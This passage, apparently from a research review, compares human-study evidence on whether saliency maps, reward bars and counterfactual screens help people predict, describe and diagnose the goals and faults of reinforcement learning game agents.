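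Researchers cannot rely on computed scores in place of people's judgments. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compared computed quality scores with people's judgments on three datasets. The correlations were generally weak and varied between datasets, and combining more of the scores did not reliably improve predictions of those judgments.

Experts' ratings may be more informative than the general public's. Shymanski and colleagues cite a review arguing that satisfaction is a better guide when it comes from people who know both the subject and the system. This is a reasonable argument for asking experienced developers for their opinions, but neither of Towers's surveys tests the review's claim.

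Xiong and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that relying too much on human evaluation favors persuasive explanations over ones that make the system transparent. This objection applies most strongly to ratings, because an explanation that is merely persuasive can raise ratings but can't help people identify the agent's goal.

Some studies now measure both how well people perform and how they rate the explanation. *ReShap* (2026) had 50 people use a decision tree to work out an agent's next action in Ms. Pacman, recorded their accuracy and response times, and then asked how much they trusted the tree on a five-point scale. The lowest rating means that a person would not rely on the tree's decisions at all, so someone who understood the tree perfectly but thought it played badly should give it a low rating.

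## What other human studies found when they asked different questions

Chess players solved more puzzles with SARFA maps, but people who used the maps to identify an agent's goal did no better than guessing. Saliency maps may therefore help with only some questions. Other researchers have asked people to predict an agent's next action, describe how it chooses actions, spot a faulty agent or work out an agent's main priority. None of the studies in this section used SARFA, but several used related saliency maps, and some tested explanations that show rewards or consequences.

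### Predicting the next action

Iyer and colleagues tested their object-based maps on 40 people recruited at the University of Pittsburgh. Everyone watched clips of Ms. Pacman that stopped just before she had to choose a direction. Half of the participants then saw the last three frames as screenshots, and the other half saw them as saliency maps. Over ten clips, the map group predicted 58.0% of the moves correctly and the screenshot group 56.5%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the published standard deviations, runs from about −6 to 9 percentage points, so the maps could have had a modest benefit but not a large one. The chance level varied from clip to clip with the number of open directions.

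The maps had a disadvantage in this comparison because they replaced the screenshots and did not clearly show what each object was. But the last map was computed for the move that participants had to predict, so it also contained a hint, like the maps in the chess study.

The effect of the maps varied between clips (p = 0.005 in an overall test). In one clip, Ms. Pacman could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some dots. Three quarters of the screenshot group expected her to go for the cherry, while 60% of the map group correctly predicted that she would go down. The map group did better in two clips and the screenshot group in one, but none of these three differences would remain significant after correcting for testing ten clips. The maps may help most when the agent plays differently from a person.

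The same 40 people also did an easier task. They watched a clip and judged whether three saliency maps came from that clip or from another in which Ms. Pacman was in the same area but moved differently. They were right 61.0% of the time, clearly above the 50% expected from guessing. Their accuracy rose from 56.5% in the first ten trials to 65.5% in the last ten, so practice may help people read the maps.

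Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, compared saliency maps with *reward decomposition*, which splits each Q-value by the kind of reward:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a)$$

Here *c* stands for a kind of reward, such as eating dots or losing a life. At the junction in the earlier example, the split might look like this (the numbers are invented):

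| Action | Dots | Blue ghosts | Losing a life | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.5 | 5.0 | −0.2 | 6.3 |
| Up | 6.0 | 0 | −0.2 | 5.8 |
| Left | 4.1 | 0 | −2.0 | 2.1 |

Reward decomposition requires researchers to divide the reward into kinds and train the agent to estimate each one separately. Participants see the parts of the Q-value as a bar chart, from which they can tell, for example, that the agent goes right because of a blue ghost. TRD Summarisation also splits the Q-value, but by time rather than by kind.

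Anderson and colleagues built a simple strategy game in which the agent had to attack one of four areas of the map, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. They recruited 124 people at Oregon State University who had never taken an AI course. For each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which area the agent would attack, then saw what it did. Depending on their group, they also saw saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. Because the explanations came after each prediction, they could not reveal the answer, but participants could use them for later predictions.

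No group did best on every decision. In four of the decisions, at least 75% of the people without explanations were right. In two others, the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar ones, and every group scored 25% or less. Nobody in the group with only reward bars got one of these right.

In three further decisions, people with both explanations did worst and people with neither did best. Too much information may have been the problem, since the group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) also measured mental workload with a standard questionnaire and found that the combined explanation demanded disproportionately more effort.

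### Describing how the agent decides

After the last decision, the same 124 people described in writing how the agent chose its attacks. The researchers scored each description mainly on four basic ideas, such as the agent trying to maximise its score. Only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with neither (p = 0.005), and Anderson and colleagues conclude that people needed both.

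That conclusion is probably too strong. The researchers also compared everyone who saw reward bars with everyone who did not (p = 0.012), and did the same for saliency maps (p = 0.086). The bars raised scores by about 0.46 standard deviations, the maps by about 0.31 and the combination by about 0.74. The combined effect is close to the sum of the other two, so each explanation may have contributed separately. With about 31 people in each group, the study had less than a 50% chance of detecting either contribution alone.

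The descriptions also differed in content. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent maximises its score, 36 had seen reward bars, far more than the half expected if the bars made no difference. Only eight people noticed a flaw in the agent's estimates, and all eight had seen the bars. The estimates included large penalties for hitting friendly units, even though the agent attacked those units only when it had no other option. It had learned these estimates while still making random exploratory moves, some of which hit friendly units.

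Saliency maps seemed to help people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was close to dying. Ten of the 15 people who mentioned this had seen the maps, but that split could easily be due to chance.

In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 people answered questions about how several agents coordinated their tasks. They gave more correct answers with the paper's new summary than with side-by-side flowcharts of each agent's likely tasks, but showed only a limited preference for it. Both summaries described whole policies, so the result is not direct evidence about explanations of single actions.

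### Spotting a faulty agent

Some agents play well for the wrong reasons. Greydanus and colleagues trained one on Breakout by adding a row of "hint" pixels to the screen that encoded an expert agent's move. The agent learned to rely on them. A comparison agent saw random pixels in the same place and had to learn from the game itself. The researchers could not tell the two agents apart by watching them play.

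Thirty-one students watched videos of both agents, first without saliency maps and then with them. They were asked which agent had the more robust strategy, and could answer that they couldn't tell.

| Answer | Video only | Video with saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| The comparison agent (correct) | 11 | 18 |
| The agent that relied on hints | 15 | 8 |
| Can't tell | 5 | 5 |

Random guessing among the three answers would be right a third of the time. The proportion of correct answers rose from 35% to 58%, but Greydanus and colleagues report no significance test, and the published totals do not show how many people switched to or away from the right answer. The p-value would be about 0.02 if seven people switched to it and nobody switched away, but about 0.09 if ten switched to it and three switched away. Everyone saw the maps second, so some of the improvement could have come from watching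 the agents again.

The students did better when asked what the agent was looking at, which is the question saliency maps are designed to answer. With the maps, 21 of the 31 said that the faulty agent relied mainly on the hint pixels. The fault was an ideal case for saliency maps because the agent relied on something that should not have mattered.

Sixty people at Oregon State University used counterfactual explanations to try to find a subtler fault. Two agents played Space Invaders about equally well, but one could not see its own ship. Participants first watched both agents play, then looked at ten screens from each. Each screen was shown next to an altered version in which the agent would supposedly choose another action, with the differences highlighted.

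Half of the participants saw altered screens drawn by a neural network that changed the original as little as possible. The other half saw similar screens on which the agent had acted differently, which the researchers found by searching 25 million recorded steps.

| Altered screens | Found the faulty agent from video alone | Found it after the explanations | Also named the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
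| Drawn by a network | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Taken from recorded play | 19 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 5 of 30 |

With two agents and four possible faults, a blind guess would name the right agent and the right fault 12.5% of the time. The drawn screens worked well because they never moved the faulty agent's ship, which suggested that the ship's position did not affect the agent's decisions. The recorded screens often differed from the originals in many ways at once, so readers could not tell which difference mattered.

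Both groups had highlights and a chart summarising their own earlier answers, so neither feature can explain the gap between them. The drawn screens did better even though other participants had rated them less realistic than real ones. DSE also relies on recorded play, but its viewers only have to watch a clip, not compare two screens in detail.

### Telling agents' priorities apart

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020), in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, came closest to testing whether saliency maps help people recognise goals. They trained three Pacman agents. One learned from the ordinary score, one received rewards only for energy pills, and one received a large extra penalty when a ghost caught it. About 130 people recruited online watched five short clips of each agent. The clips showed either important moments, selected by a version of HIGHLIGHTS, or random ones.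 Half of the people shown each kind of clip also saw a green saliency map over the video, which gave four groups of 33 or 34 people.

Participants chose up to three objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, gaining points for correct choices and losing them for wrong ones. They also chose which of two agents they would want to play for them, a question on which random guessing would score 50%.

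| Clips shown | Score for choosing objects, without maps | With maps | Picked the better agent, without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important moments | 2.50 | 2.55 | 70% | 71% |
| Random moments | 1.50 | 0.73 | 54% | 65% |

The choice of clips mattered more than the maps. People who saw clips of important moments scored higher on choosing objects (p = 0.008 without maps) and more often identified the object the agent was trained to pursue. Huber and colleagues conclude that the clips helped people understand the agents' goals and the maps helped them understand what the agents paid attention to.

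When the clips were random, the maps may even have lowered people's scores for choosing objects. Huber and colleagues tested only whether the maps *raised* these scores (p = 0.965), but the same test in the opposite direction would give a p-value of about 0.035. With random clips, the maps did seem to help people pick the better agent, but this result was not quite significant (p = 0.062).

Most people did not mention the green highlighting when they justified their answers. Some found it hard to follow in a video. In pilot studies, others took widely scattered highlights as a sign of a careful agent, but the agent had not yet learned what was important. The highlighting also changed little from one action to another. SARFA is designed to avoid that weakness, so it might have done better.

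Counterfactual images worked better on a similar question. An experiment with 81 people used the blue-ghost and fear-ghosts agents mentioned earlier and a third agent rewarded only for energy pills. Everyone saw five screens from each agent's play and the action it chose. Two groups also saw counterfactual versions of the screens, drawn by a neural network using an older method for one group and a newer method for the other. Participants could choose up to two of six objects, and scored a point if they picked the object that the agent's strategy centred on and nothing else except Pacman.

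Participants scored an average of 0.80 out of three with no altered screens, 1.18 with the older method and 1.65 with the newer one. Picking one or two objects at random would score about 0.29 on average. Participants scored significantly higher with the newer method than with no altered screens (p = 0.001). In separate tests, however, the newer method's images changed these agents' actions as intended only 46% to 59% of the time.

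Neither method made people more satisfied. On a five-point scale, people without altered screens gave an average rating of 3.77, and those with the older method gave 3.20. The images also did not help people choose the agent that would score the most points or survive the longest. To choose well, people also had to know the game well enough to judge which strategy would work.

Reward bars helped people compare an agent's priorities. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 127 people judged agents that drove on a highway and 159 judged agents that played Pacman. They said which of two rewards an agent prioritized, such as driving fast or changing lanes, or whether it gave both equal priority, so chance level was 33%. Some participants saw short videos, and others saw still images with reward bars. The bars led to more correct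 answers in both settings (with randomly chosen moments, p = 0.014 on the highway and p < 0.001 in Pacman).

Reward bars had mixed results in harder cases. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People who saw videos ranked these correctly 18% or 26% of the time, depending on how the researchers chose the moments. With reward bars, the figures were 44% and 55%. For a Pacman agent that valued blue ghosts only slightly more than dots, no group was right more than 31% of the time, so even people with reward bars did no better than chance.

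Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward decomposition may have been "too suited" to the task. In Pacman, they had worked out the correct answers partly from the agents' Q-values, which the reward decomposition bars also show. Reading the tallest bar could therefore be enough to answer correctly.

Another method shows what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. A video plays the agent's actual course alongside the one that would have followed from its second-best action. Researchers compared this with reward bars in two experiments on the highway agents, with 115 and 49 people:

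| Explanation | Correct in the first experiment | Correct in the second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Clips only | 31% | Not tested |
| Video of the alternative | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Both | 64% | 63% |

The chance level is uncertain. The example question names two rewards, which suggests 50%, but the researchers describe 42% and 45% as better than random, which makes sense only if participants had a third option. The combination beat each explanation alone in both experiments (p < 0.001). However, it also included reward bars for the second-best action, which people with reward bars alone did not see, and these may account for some of the improvement. In the second experiment, about half of the participants ranked the combination last, even though they did best with it.

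### Whether saliency maps help with any question

Saliency maps helped most when people had to identify which parts of the screen an agent used. Most students in Greydanus and colleagues' study identified the hint pixels, and people who saw the maps in Huber and colleagues' study more often noticed that the agents relied on the area around Pacman.

There is weaker evidence that the maps help people describe an agent's strategy. Huber and colleagues found that people who saw important clips wrote somewhat better descriptions when they also had maps, scoring 2.13 against 1.50 without them (one-sided p = 0.088). Anderson and colleagues found a similar effect (p = 0.086), although half of the people who saw maps in their study also had reward bars. Combining the two results gives a p-value of about 0.03. This may overstate the evidence, because Huber and colleagues measured several outcomes and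 description quality was one of the few that favoured the maps.

Neither prediction study found a general advantage for saliency maps. No study here found that maps helped people identify goals, but only Huber and colleagues came close to testing this. The studies also made their maps in different ways. For example, Anderson and colleagues changed properties such as an object's health or size, while Huber and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation. So poor results with one method do not prove that SARFA would fail on the same question.

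### Whether rewards and consequences reveal goals better

Reward bars, altered screens and clips of important moments all helped people understand what agents were pursuing. This fits the success of DSE, but the experiments differ in several ways, so it is risky to compare their scores with SARFA's in the goal experiment.

Participants in the goal experiment could not infer an agent's goal from the screens alone, but participants in the other studies of agents' priorities saw moments from each agent's own play. An agent that hunts blue ghosts will often appear near them, which may explain why people who saw only five screens and the chosen actions scored 0.80, compared with 0.29 for guessing.

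Participants in those studies also saw four to eight moments from the same agent before they answered, while Towers and colleagues' participants judged each goal from a single screen and its explanation. Seeing several moments gives people more chances to notice a pattern, whatever kind of explanation comes with them.

People in the other studies may also have been better prepared. Huber and colleagues had participants play Pacman first and pass a quiz on the game and the maps, and paid a bonus for each correct answer. Septon and colleagues also used quizzes and bonuses. Towers and colleagues paid everyone the same and had a less strict comprehension check. Better preparation might have helped with SARFA, although Huber and colleagues' maps did little to help even people who had passed the quiz.

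These differences do not affect comparisons within a single experiment, where reward bars beat videos, and altered screens beat unaltered ones. But the bars had the advantage of labels such as "blue ghosts", which name the reward, as a TRD chart does not. Each of Towers and colleagues' agents had only one or two kinds of reward, so labelled bars would have revealed the goal. Videos of alternative actions and altered screens do not name the reward, so comparing SARFA with them on the same 20 screens would be fairer.
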